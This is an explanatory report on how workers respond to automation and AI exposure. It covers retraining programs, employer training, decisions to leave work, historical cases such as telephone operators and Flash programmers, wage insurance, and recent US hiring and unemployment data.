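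Only three of 23 broad occupational groups scored above zero: legal work, computing and mathematics, and arts, design and media. Office and administrative support came second to last.

The August version also estimates that 25% to 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable", using a simpler test. An occupation passes if its average trainee gained at least as much as the match in both exposure and earnings. Among initially highly exposed occupations, only 21% to 23% passed. These shares are less impressive than they look because about a quarter of occupations would pass by chance if training had no effect and trainees were equally likely to do better or worse than their matches on each measure.

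### Does the program move people into less routine work?

Jacobs, who had already warned against relying on retraining, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with Canedy in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026). The paper uses more than 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023. Fewer than 5% of the records involved formal training, and most of the rest involved lighter help such as job matching and career advice.

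Their Retrainability Index scores each participant:

index = 0.5 × W − 0.25 × C − 0.25 × R

The index combines changes in a person's pay and in how much routine mental and routine manual work their job involves. It runs from −1 to 1, and any score above zero counts as a success, so someone who returns to the same job at slightly higher pay is a success. By this standard, 61% of trainees and 58% of other participants succeeded, but the typical score was barely above zero.

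About 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Most people changed occupation, but usually to one with a similar amount of routine work. The results by occupation use only the roughly 230,000 records, about 1% of the total, that had the pay and occupation data needed to calculate the score. For a larger group, Jacobs and Canedy used the average task mix of each person's industry, a poor substitute that explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in how people's occupational tasks actually changed.

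Trainees were more likely than other participants to reduce their routine work. About 39% moved to jobs with less routine mental work and 29% to jobs with less routine manual work, compared with about 22% of other participants. Jacobs and Canedy call these differences slight, but the gap between 39% and 22% seems substantial. On average, however, trainees' jobs became a little more routine, especially in manual work. The paper describes these average changes as small improvements, but its index scores are consistent only if the changes are increases in routine work. An increase would be less surprising given that truck driving was the most common occupation after training, at 16%.

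Higher pay accounts for most of the successes, but Jacobs and Canedy suspect that much of the increase was a rebound from Ashenfelter's dip, the fall in pay before enrollment. Trainees in 2023 had earned about half as much as other participants before they entered the program, so even an entry-level job could look like a large gain. When Jacobs and Canedy matched trainees with similar participants who didn't train, training lowered the index by 0.009.

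Apprenticeships did better, with about 71% of apprentices scoring above zero. In the matched comparison, an apprenticeship raised the index by 0.038. The gain came from pay, since apprentices' jobs were on average as routine as before. The estimate is based on only 1,483 matched pairs. Apprentices were younger than other participants and more likely to have a job when they joined, and the matching didn't remove all the differences between the groups.

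### How much the two studies disagree

| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Trainees and similar people who had only job-search help | All participants before and after the program |
| Measure of exposure | Tasks suited to machine learning | Routine tasks |
| Main outcome | Earnings | Earnings and routine work combined |
| Follow-up | Three quarters | Four quarters |

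Much of the disagreement comes from these differences. A customer service representative who becomes a truck driver moves to work that is much less exposed to AI but may involve more routine manual tasks, so the move could count as a success in one study and a failure in the other. The finding that the program rarely changes people's exposure is also based mostly on people who received no training.

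The matched results could both be right, although they seem to conflict more directly because both compare trainees with participants who didn't train. The pay part of Jacobs and Canedy's index uses a scale similar to a logarithm, so ordinary raises add very little to it. If the scale runs from zero to $30,000 a quarter, a 13% raise adds only about 0.006 to the index. A small increase in routine work would cancel that out, so training could lower the index slightly and still raise pay by as much as Hyman and colleagues estimate.

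Researchers disagree about whether training caused those raises, and Jacobs and Canedy doubt that matching can show it. The randomized trial of the earlier program can't settle the question, because access to training raised enrollment so little that a return of $1,466 a quarter would have produced a difference of only about $530 a year between the groups. Still, a return as large as $2,900 needs stronger evidence than matching can provide. The follow-up in both studies is also too short to show whether the new skills kept their value.

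### Who the exposed trainees were

In the August version, customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were the most common occupations among trainees in the most exposed fifth. Together they made up about 14% of all trainees from more exposed occupations. Trainees in the study had earned an average of about $40,000 a year. In Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?*, co-author Karen Ni warns against applying the results to everyone and notes that the trainees could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as the closure of a regional office.

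The results are probably more relevant to clerical and administrative staff than to exposed professionals. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates that 6.1 million US workers are in highly exposed occupations whose workers would have difficulty adapting to job loss. Most do clerical or administrative work. An accountant earning $70,000 would usually have more savings and options, but also a higher salary to replace.

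Both studies also mostly describe people adjusting to older technology, since their data end before today's AI agents appeared. Someone whose retraining moved them into a less exposed occupation in 2023 may now be doing work that these agents can partly do.

### Retraining by employers

Workers who keep their jobs may be able to retrain without enrolling in a public program. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has surveyed firms in New York and northern New Jersey about AI every August since 2024. *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (Abel et al., 2025), on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that firms using AI were much more likely to retrain workers than to lay them off. Among service firms that used AI, the share retraining workers rose from 24% in 2024 to 35% in 2025 (Ma, 2025, *You're much more likely to get retrained than fired due to AI*). The 2026 results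 are in *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026).

| Service firms | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 25% | 40% | 61% |
| Of those, retrained workers because of AI | 24% | 35% | Just over a third |
| Of those, laid off workers because of AI | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Of those, hired fewer workers because of AI | Not asked | 12% | About 15% |

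The share of firms using AI that retrained workers hardly changed in 2026, but many more firms were using AI. The share of all service firms retraining workers rose from about 6% in 2024 to 14% in 2025 and about a fifth in 2026. Retraining was less common in manufacturing, where just over 20% of firms using AI did it in 2026.

These figures count firms, so a company that trains one accountant counts as much as one that trains its whole staff. In the typical service firm that used AI, only 17% of workers used it in 2026. The survey also doesn't measure whether the training raised anyone's pay or protected their job.

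Most of this training helps people do their current jobs rather than preparing them for a new occupation. Firms taught workers to use chatbots, write better prompts, automate routine tasks and check AI output for errors. Some held formal workshops, while others relied on colleagues to share what they had learned. One firm had introduced AI to handle incoming and outgoing payments under human supervision. Its accounting staff would have had to learn the new system but could have stayed in the same occupation.

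Lack of training may also slow the use of AI. Hyman and colleagues cite a survey of Danish workers in occupations highly exposed to ChatGPT, in which 43% named the need for more training as the largest barrier to using it.

Employers have good reason to train people whose work they still need, but less reason to prepare someone for a career elsewhere. In *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring*, Athreya (2026), the New York Fed's research director, sees the surveys as evidence that AI's early effects may be gradual, but warns that the value of specialized workers' only skills could suddenly collapse. An accountant in that position might get little help from a workshop on writing AI prompts. The survey doesn't cover training for people who have already lost their jobs.

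## When workers leave instead of adapting

An accountant may have to spend months learning new software even when an employer pays for the training, and one who plans to retire soon may prefer to stop working. Leaving work is therefore partly a choice, and economists can analyze it in the same way as retraining or changing occupations.

### The condition for leaving work

Leaving work is the best option when it is worth more than both staying in the occupation and moving to another one. Suppose a worker has N years left before retirement and would have b dollars a year without a job, counting benefits and the money value of free time. Ignoring interest, the gains from working instead of leaving are:

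staying: N × (w_s − b) − K

moving: N × (w_m − b) − C

Here w_s is yearly pay in the old occupation, K is the cost of learning the new technology, w_m is yearly pay in the best alternative occupation, and C is the switching cost. The worker leaves if both results are negative.

Suppose new software cuts an accountant's pay from $70,000 to $55,000 and takes $40,000 worth of time and effort to learn. Another occupation pays $50,000 and costs $30,000 to enter. Without a job, the accountant would have $25,000 a year in benefits that workers can't claim and free time worth $20,000, so b is $45,000. The table first assumes the accountant has five years left to work, then changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

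| Situation | Gain from staying | Gain from moving | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years left | +$10,000 | −$5,000 | Stay |
| Ten years left | +$60,000 | +$20,000 | Stay |
| Three years left | −$10,000 | −$15,000 | Leave work |
| Benefits $5,000 a year higher | −$15,000 | −$30,000 | Leave work |
| Learning costs $20,000 more | −$10,000 | −$5,000 | Leave work |
| Layoff, with no other accounting jobs | Not possible | −$5,000 | Leave work |
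| The same layoff, switching costs $10,000 less | Not possible | +$5,000 | Move |

Years left to work matter because K and C are one-time costs, which is also why retraining stops paying off at some age, whereas income without a job matters every year. In the United States, the rules for disability insurance become more lenient at age 50. Easier access to benefits lowers employment from that age, so Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) had to correct for this in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*.

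Changing jobs also tends to be harder for older workers, partly because they search for longer. *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (Pizzinelli and Tavares, 2025) uses US survey data from 2010 to 2019 to compare how long unemployed male college graduates took to find a job. Those aged 21 to 34 took just under three months, and those aged 55 to 69 took about two months longer. If many colleagues are competing for the same jobs, the search takes even longer, and some people give up.

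### What counts as a typical response

Leaving work could count as the typical response to a technology if more than half of the workers already in the occupation stop working, or if they stop more often than people in comparable jobs. These two standards can give opposite answers. If 60 of every 100 telephone operators stop working within ten years of a switch to automatic exchanges, most have left. But if 56 of every 100 similar women in other jobs also stop, the switch accounts for only four of the 60 exits. If another technology triples the exit rate from 5% to 15%, 85% of the workers are still working.

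It makes sense to require both a majority and the comparison, because the majority shows that exit is common and the comparison shows that technology contributes to it. If only the comparison holds, technology has made exit more common without making it typical.

### Telephone operators

Telephone operators are the clearest test, because a machine suddenly took over their main task in each city. In 1920, operators made up about 2% of the female workforce in the United States. They connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced most local operators in more than half of its network with mechanical switches that let callers dial numbers themselves. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the cutover to mechanical switching took a few minutes.

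Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found the dates of these cutovers in company archives and thousands of newspaper articles. They focused on 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, which usually switched all at once. Similar cities often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't switch until 1939. After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%.

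Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual operators from one census to the next. Many of the women changed their names when they married, so they used family trees that genealogists had built online, which link a woman's records before and after marriage. They traced about 27,000 operators for ten years from 1920 or 1930, and matched most of them with working women of similar age and background in the same neighborhood.

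The comparison removes differences between cities as well as differences between operators and other women. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50% of operators in cities with a cutover were still working ten years later, compared with 52% of their matched neighbors, a gap of −2 percentage points. In cities without a cutover, 57% of operators and 52% of neighbors were still working, a gap of +5 points. The estimated effect of the cutover would be −2 − 5 = −7 points, which is close to what Feigenbaum and Gross found for operators aged 26 and over.

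| Effect of a cutover ten years later, in percentage points | All ages | Aged 26 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator in the industry | −8 to −9 | −12 to −14 |
| Still working in any job | −4 | −7 to −8 |
| In a lower-paying occupation, among those working | +10 | +6 to +9 |

The effects look small for such an abrupt change because few women stayed operators for ten years anyway, with staff turnover reaching 40% a year. Operators in other cities were more likely than their neighbors to be working as operators ten years later, and the 8-point drop is about a third of that gap. Among those who kept working, a cutover also lowered the typical pay of their new occupation by about 5% to 6%. That estimate is based on women's typical earnings in each occupation in 1940, because earlier censuses didn't record individual wages.

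Feigenbaum and Gross found that 41% of the women they followed, both operators and neighbors, were still working after ten years. Most would have stopped even without the machines, often after marrying. Among women aged 26 and over, 57% were still working. The cutovers lowered that share for operators, but probably not below half. By the stricter definition, automation therefore made exit from work more common among older operators, but exit wasn't their typical response.

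Leaving work was closer to typical among the women whom the machines pushed out of the occupation. For operators aged 26 and over, the share working fell about 47% to 63% as much as the share still working as operators, depending on the statistical model. Roughly half of the older women who would otherwise have stayed operators seem to have had no job ten years later.

At the time, the US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had rehired 18 of them, and 33 had found work elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. The other 27, about a third, had no new job. Many of those who had found work had been unemployed first and now earned less.

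### Why later cohorts found other work

Young women who reached working age after a cutover did much better than the older operators. Feigenbaum and Gross compared women aged 16 to 25 in successive censuses and found that the share who were working barely changed after a cutover, even though one of their most common jobs had almost disappeared. The margin of error is wide enough that a small fall is possible. The census also counted people as working if they were in the labor force and reported an occupation, which may include some job seekers.

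Among young women with jobs, the share working as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points. Women in their early twenties often took office jobs that paid about as much as operating a switchboard. Those under 21 more often became waitresses, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%.

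Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might have wanted a stenographer to take notes on patients but been unable to compete with the telephone company for staff. Lower wages could also have led employers to hire the extra women. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that the women's wages had fallen, although they couldn't rule out changes of up to 10% in either direction. They also found no sign that young white women had pushed other groups out of these jobs.

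This recovery depended on local demand. Cutovers did reduce young women's employment in cities that the Great Depression hit hardest and in cities where manufacturing, which mostly employed men, dominated the economy.

Entrants rarely had reason to leave work. They had decades ahead of them and no experience to lose, so learning a different job was worthwhile even if the cost was large. An operator of 40 had fewer years to recover that cost, and few other employers wanted her experience. If she was married, she might have her husband's wages to live on, and many employers of the time preferred not to hire married women.

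### Computers and retirement

Office computers spread more slowly than automatic telephone exchanges, and workers could usually choose to stay. Economists have found that computers led some older workers to stay in their jobs longer and others to retire early.

*Technological Change and Retirement Decisions of Older Workers* (Bartel and Sicherman, 1993) compared older American men in industries with different rates of technological change. Men tended to retire later where technology had been advancing steadily, but sooner when the pace of change rose unexpectedly. People in steadily changing industries train throughout their careers, so they have less to learn when a new system arrives. A sudden change requires a lot of learning at once, and older workers have little time left to benefit from it.

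In *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers*, Friedberg (2003) found that people who used computers at work retired later than those who didn't. This is partly because people who expect to retire soon don't bother to learn how to use them. Friedberg found that approaching retirement, more than age itself, explained why older workers used computers less. After trying to account for this, Friedberg still concluded that using a computer made people retire later.

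Hudomiet and Willis (2022), in *Computerization, Obsolescence and the Length of Working Life*, used the fact that computers reached different occupations at different times. Older workers started using them later than younger colleagues but eventually caught up. While the gap lasted, older workers' wages suffered and more of them stopped working. The increase in early exits was therefore temporary, although those who had retired didn't necessarily come back.

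The accountant example in the table shows how the same technology can lead one worker to retire and another to stay. With three years left, an accountant who still has to learn the software would lose $10,000 by staying, so they retire. A colleague of the same age and ability who learned it years ago has already paid the $40,000 cost, so they gain $30,000 by staying and keep working.

### Why experienced workers may decline to relearn

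Workers can also stay without learning the new technology and accept lower pay. MacDonald and Weisbach (2004) model this case in *The Economics of Has-beens*. Each generation learns the technology of its youth, and later technology arrives at random. The model assumes that older workers don't find it worthwhile to update their skills. Young people with the new skills produce more, which lowers the price of everyone's work, so older workers earn less for the same output.

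Suppose a senior accountant prepares 100 sets of accounts a year at $700 each and earns $70,000. New software lets younger accountants prepare 150 sets each, and competition lowers the price to $560. The younger accountants now earn $84,000 each, while the senior one earns $56,000. Learning the software would take a year without income, costing $56,000, and would then raise the senior accountant's earnings by $28,000 a year. The senior accountant would need more than three years left to work, including the year of learning, to come out ahead.

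Declining to learn the software can therefore be sensible, even for someone who could master it. Workers who decline don't necessarily stop working. The senior accountant still earns $56,000, which is more than the $45,000 that life without a job is worth in the earlier example. If the price fell to $440, pay would drop to $44,000, and an accountant close to retirement would do better to stop working.

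How far the price falls depends on demand. If clients ordered many more sets of accounts when the price fell, the senior accountant would lose little. Washington University's *Advances in technology impact value of workers' skills* uses architects as an example of demand that hardly grew, because cheaper designs don't lead people to build much more. Younger architects who could use computer-aided design took over much of the market, and the average older architect came to earn less than a typical younger one.

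The model also predicts that young people will avoid occupations where they expect technology to keep advancing, since they would later become has-beens themselves. But it assumes that older workers don't update their skills, so it can explain how much they lose but not how many would refuse to learn. The patent evidence from Kogan and colleagues supports the broad pattern. Older and better-paid incumbents lost the most from technology that raised demand for their occupation.

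### Flash programmers

Workers can also abandon a declining skill without leaving work. Adobe Flash was widely used to make online games, advertisements and animations. In April 2010, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, announced that the company's phones and tablets would not support it. Horton and Tambe (2020), in *The Death of a Technical Skill*, found that openings for Flash work on a large freelancing website had fallen by more than 80% by 2015.

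Hourly pay for Flash work didn't fall. The number of applicants per opening stayed about the same, and employers didn't find it easier to fill jobs. Programmers had moved away from Flash about as quickly as the jobs disappeared. Soon after the announcement, more people were leaving Flash work than entering it. Those who stayed increased their hours from about 40 a month to nearly 60.

Horton and Tambe also compared about 1,400 people who had done Flash work before the announcement with similar freelancers who hadn't. The Flash workers were no more likely to leave the website, and their average pay across all projects did not fall. They worked roughly 10% fewer hours, with an estimated drop of about 20% for someone who had done only Flash work. They also began applying for jobs less like their previous ones while Flash openings were still fairly plentiful.

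People had a reason to leave before pay fell, because programmers learn on the job and part of the reward for a project is the experience. When a skill has no future, that part of the reward disappears. Horton and Tambe show this with a model of two skills and a career in two equal stages. A beginner in either skill is only a fraction y as productive as an experienced worker. If the dying skill will be useless in the second stage, beginners choose it only if:

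pay in the dying skill / pay in the other skill = 1 + β × (1 − y) / y

or more, where β is how much they value second-stage pay relative to first-stage pay. Suppose the other skill pays experienced workers $40 an hour, beginners are 80% as productive, and β is 1. Beginners in the other skill earn $32 and later $40. Beginners in Flash earn 80% of the Flash rate and then have to start again at $32. Flash must pay at least $50 to attract them.

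An experienced Flash programmer in the last stage of a career would earn only a beginner's $32 after switching, so staying is better as long as Flash pays more than that. When Flash pays between $32 and $50, no new workers enter and all of these older workers stay. Pay in a declining skill can therefore hold steady or even rise, because employers have to compete for the remaining workers.

Many of the programmers studied in *The Death of a Technical Skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2025) were young enough to think like beginners, and some already had another skill to fall back on. The paper reports that the younger programmers moved fastest. Its summary suggests that employers with old systems to maintain could look for older workers, who care less about a skill's future.

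In the 2020 version, however, older programmers who stayed seemed to lose both pay and hours, while younger ones got modest raises. The average obscured this loss among older programmers, who were the least able to move.

Flash programmers were also well placed to switch, because some of their experience carried over to other programming and demand for other web skills was growing. The website's other markets were so large that the arrival of former Flash programmers had little effect on pay there. Official statistics would barely have shown the change, because they would have counted most of these people as software developers both before and after.

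### Choosing to leave and having to leave

Surveys may record an accountant as retired whether she left voluntarily because the new software wasn't worth learning or retired after a layoff, when she had less choice.

Pizzinelli and Tavares found that older workers were less likely than younger ones to become unemployed in any given month, and less likely to change employer, industry or occupation. Long service protects many of them from layoffs, and few risk quitting without another job. But those who do lose a job take longer to find another, so a layoff can turn into early retirement.

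A worker who leaves voluntarily can still have lost something. Before the software arrived, the accountant with five years left gained 5 × ($70,000 − $45,000) = $125,000 by working instead of retiring. After the layoff, retirement is the best remaining choice, but the accountant has still lost that $125,000. Someone who was going to retire in a few weeks loses almost nothing. So the reason a worker gives for leaving doesn't show how much they have lost.

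### Wage insurance after 50

Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the pay cut when displaced workers take a lower-paid job, which makes such jobs more attractive to those too close to retirement to benefit from training.

The United States offered wage insurance through Trade Adjustment Assistance to people aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to trade. They didn't have to retrain to qualify. If their new job paid less than the old one, the program paid up to half the difference for up to two years. From 2011, the payments could total at most $10,000, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year.

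In the earlier example, a laid-off accountant with five years left loses $5,000 by taking a job at $50,000 instead of retiring. The program pays half of the $20,000 pay cut, or $10,000 a year, so the accountant reaches its limit in one year. The payment turns the $5,000 loss into a $5,000 gain, so the accountant takes the job.

To measure the effect on real workers, Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared people who lost their jobs shortly before turning 50 with people who were slightly older. They used records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. Since disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, they subtracted any jump at that age among workers whose petitions for assistance had failed:

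effect = jump at 50 among approved workers − jump at 50 among refused workers

Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. Over four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 (26%) more, before counting the insurance payments. Almost all of this gain came from returning to work sooner. Eligible workers spent nearly four months less out of work in total, and their new jobs were no worse than those of younger workers. Hyman, Kovak and Leive estimate that the program paid for itself through higher taxes and lower unemployment benefits.

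These results cover everyone who was eligible, including people who never received a payment. The main estimates focus on workers who were likely to know about the program, and the effects were smaller where fewer people were likely to use it.

Wage insurance didn't change how many displaced workers switched industries, although most did so anyway, and it didn't lead to faster pay growth. Supporters had hoped it would help people move from declining industries to growing ones, where they could learn on the job. People in their fifties may have too few working years left for a lower-paid job to lead to a better one.

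The employment gain disappeared after four years, so the program mostly brought people back to work earlier. That is valuable, but it isn't evidence that wage insurance prevents permanent retirement. At 50, most people have many years left to work. At 62, the effect could be larger because the choice between working and retiring is more evenly balanced, or smaller because employers are less willing to hire people that age.

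*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence on how wage insurance compares with training. It followed 2,030 displaced workers in Virginia. About 30% of those aged 50 to 54 received wage insurance, while most of those aged 45 to 49 chose training. The older group was more likely to have a job during the first three years. After that, the two groups had similar employment, and the older workers' earnings were slightly lower relative to their old pay.

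If the groups were otherwise alike, wage insurance got people back to work sooner, and training led to similar or slightly better pay later. But the groups differed by about five years in both age and time with their old employer, and the records leave out people who used no services. The study also doesn't show which program cost society less.

A larger wage insurance program might work less well. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) warns that if many applicants had wage insurance, employers could offer lower pay and let the government make up part of the difference. Also, the workers in these studies had lost their jobs to trade. Wage insurance would help people displaced by technology only if there were other jobs they could do, even at lower pay.

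## Hiring, job changes and exits in AI-exposed occupations since 2022

Most people who worked in AI-exposed occupations when ChatGPT appeared seem to have stayed in work. The clearest change since then is in hiring. Employers have hired fewer young people in these occupations, and unemployed people who used to work in them have a harder time finding a job. Workers over 55 in exposed occupations have also become somewhat more likely to stop working.

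The evidence comes from three kinds of data, each with its own blind spots.

| Data | Latest month used | What they show well | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US payroll records | June 2026 | Headcount by age and occupation | Where people go after leaving |
| US household survey | August 2026 | Moves in and out of work | Small groups, because the samples are small |
| Danish job records linked to a survey on AI use | December 2024 | Whether AI users fare differently | Anything since 2024 |

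### Fewer young people on the payroll

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many US employers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using GPT-4's beta scores, and tracked employment in each group from November 2022.

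Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (1 − 89/110). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

The 19% figure mostly compares one set of young workers with the next, because nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had left that age group by June 2026. It doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Departures from employers fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, and the gap came from reduced hiring. Occupations have usually shrunk this way, because fewer new workers chose to enter them or could find jobs in them.

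Older workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, so the shortfall in their employment amounts to only about 1% of total employment.

A loss that small is easy to miss in broader statistics. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes an analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale that found the mix of occupations broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Ahn and Carollo cite other work by the lab that found the mix changing somewhat faster than in the past.

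Brynjolfsson and colleagues also distinguished occupations by how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do tasks for them, but was flat or rising where they mostly used it to help with their own work. One possible reason for the fall is that AI is better at knowledge that people have written down. A new accountant knows the accounting standards from textbooks, while a senior one has learned from experience which clients' figures need extra checking.

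### Could something else explain the gap?

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, technology firms cut back hiring after the pandemic, and remote work may have made junior staff less attractive to employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table shows employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group of occupations relative to the least exposed, from November 2022 to June 2026.

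| Also accounting for | Difference in growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Leaving out computer occupations hardly changed the result. The evidence on remote work is less settled. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and junior hiring.

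Accounting for education, the most important of the three factors, halves the gap, and accounting for all three leaves a difference small enough to be due to chance. The smaller estimate is better if employers wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, accounting for education removes part of AI's effect. Education is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears among occupations with few graduates, where it extends to workers aged up to 30.

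Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was also changing relative to the least exposed occupations before ChatGPT. This relative employment rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom and were complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level, so a return to normal doesn't explain them.

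The size of the gap across the whole economy is less certain. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the payroll data but about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The two estimates are close in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They diverge in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at small ones.

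Brookings has said it is premature to claim that AI is harming particular groups of workers. That caution still seems right about the cause of the hiring gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their own results as descriptive.

### Where new graduates went

Someone who can't get a first job in an exposed occupation may take a job in another occupation. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors started out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. Part of the drop came from graduates going into lower-paying sectors.

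Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant increase in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They also found no significant increase when they included people who wanted a job but didn't officially count as unemployed, although the rate was nearly two percentage points higher by this measure.

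These results are compatible. Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons cover recent graduates in every subject, including those whose prospects haven't changed. Also, an accounting graduate who works in a shop earns less than they would in accounting but isn't unemployed.

### Slower job finding, little extra job loss

Experienced workers also depend on hiring when they lose a job or want a better one. Ahn and Carollo compared unemployment across levels of AI exposure using the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Their most exposed group, about 4% of the labor force, includes programmers, bookkeeping clerks and others for whom AI could speed up at least three-quarters of the work. Between the end of 2022 and May 2026, this group's unemployment rate rose by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points among workers with less than half their tasks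 exposed.

Since 2022, unemployment has risen more among workers in AI-exposed occupations than among less exposed workers, such as cooks and construction laborers. In an ordinary slowdown, the less exposed workers usually see the larger rise. The main reason for the change is that unemployed people from exposed occupations became less likely to find work. Their rate of job loss edged up only slightly more than other workers' did. Exposed workers' chances of finding a job fell more in industries that were adopting AI than in those that weren't.

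Workers in the most exposed occupations also became less likely to change employers. But from 2025, more of the workers who stayed with the same employer reported that their work activities had changed, and the increase was fastest in the most exposed group. The survey question doesn't mention AI, but this is what we would expect if workers were adapting within their jobs.

Slower job finding raises unemployment even if nobody extra is laid off. Let s be the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, f the share of unemployed people who find work, and u the unemployment rate. Unemployment is steady when as many people enter it as leave it, so s × (1 − u) = f × u, which gives:

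u = s / (s + f)

Among workers with above-average AI exposure in industries with above-average AI adoption, the rate at which employed workers become unemployed has averaged 0.7% since 2012, and the rate at which unemployed workers find jobs has averaged 22.9%. Dividing the first rate by the sum of the two gives a steady-state unemployment rate of 3.0%. If the job-finding rate fell to 18% and the other rate stayed the same, steady-state unemployment would rise to 3.7%.

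Ahn and Carollo applied this formula to each group's trends, with temporary ups and downs removed, and combined the results. They estimate that the natural rate of unemployment has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since large language models arrived, or about one in every 500 people in the labor force. The natural rate is the unemployment rate when the economy is neither booming nor in a slump. A second method, based on how unequal people's chances of finding work have become, gives an increase of 0.09 to 0.14 points.

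Both estimates are uncertain, and they would also include the effects of anything else that made it harder for exposed workers to find jobs after 2022. Ahn and Carollo saw job finding recover somewhat among highly exposed workers in the first half of 2026. The payroll gap for young workers kept widening over the same months, so any recovery may have mostly helped experienced workers.

Pay has changed less than hiring. In the payroll data, which exclude bonuses and stock, base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations. Ahn and Carollo found that wages still grew faster in more exposed occupations after 2022, but by about half the previous margin. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's launch. Reduced hiring of beginners could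 account for some of that rise.

### More exits among workers over 55

Sanzenbacher used the same household survey to see whether employed people aged 55 and over were still working a year later. The comparison covers people first interviewed between 2014 and April 2025, excluding those whose second interview fell in the worst of the pandemic. It accounts for differences in education, pay and other characteristics.

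Before ChatGPT launched, older workers in AI-exposed occupations were less likely than others to stop working. Each additional standard deviation of exposure (18 points on a scale of 0 to 100) lowered the chance of stopping within a year by 0.55 percentage points. After the launch, this difference shrank by 0.50 points, to almost nothing. The table shows what this implies for three occupations.

| Predicted share of workers 55 and over who stop working within a year | Before ChatGPT | After |
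|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% |

The rise for programmers is more than a quarter, but the survey didn't measure it directly. Sanzenbacher calculated it from programmers' exposure score and the average relationship across all occupations, so the actual figure for older programmers may be higher or lower.

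Unemployment rose most clearly, by 0.28 points per standard deviation of exposure. The estimated increase in people who had stopped working and were not looking for a job was just as large, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The number who described themselves as retired barely rose. This suggests that few older workers have retired to avoid learning AI tools, although a longer job search could still end in retirement.

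The increase in older workers stopping work is consistent with little change in job loss, because Sanzenbacher's measure also depends on how quickly people find new jobs. Someone laid off in March and rehired in June still counts as working a year later. With the rates used above, about 2.8% of people working today would be unemployed in a year if 22.9% of unemployed people found a job each month. If only 18% did, the figure would be 3.4%, even with no extra layoffs. Slower hiring could therefore explain much of the increase in unemployment, but not a rise in voluntary exits.

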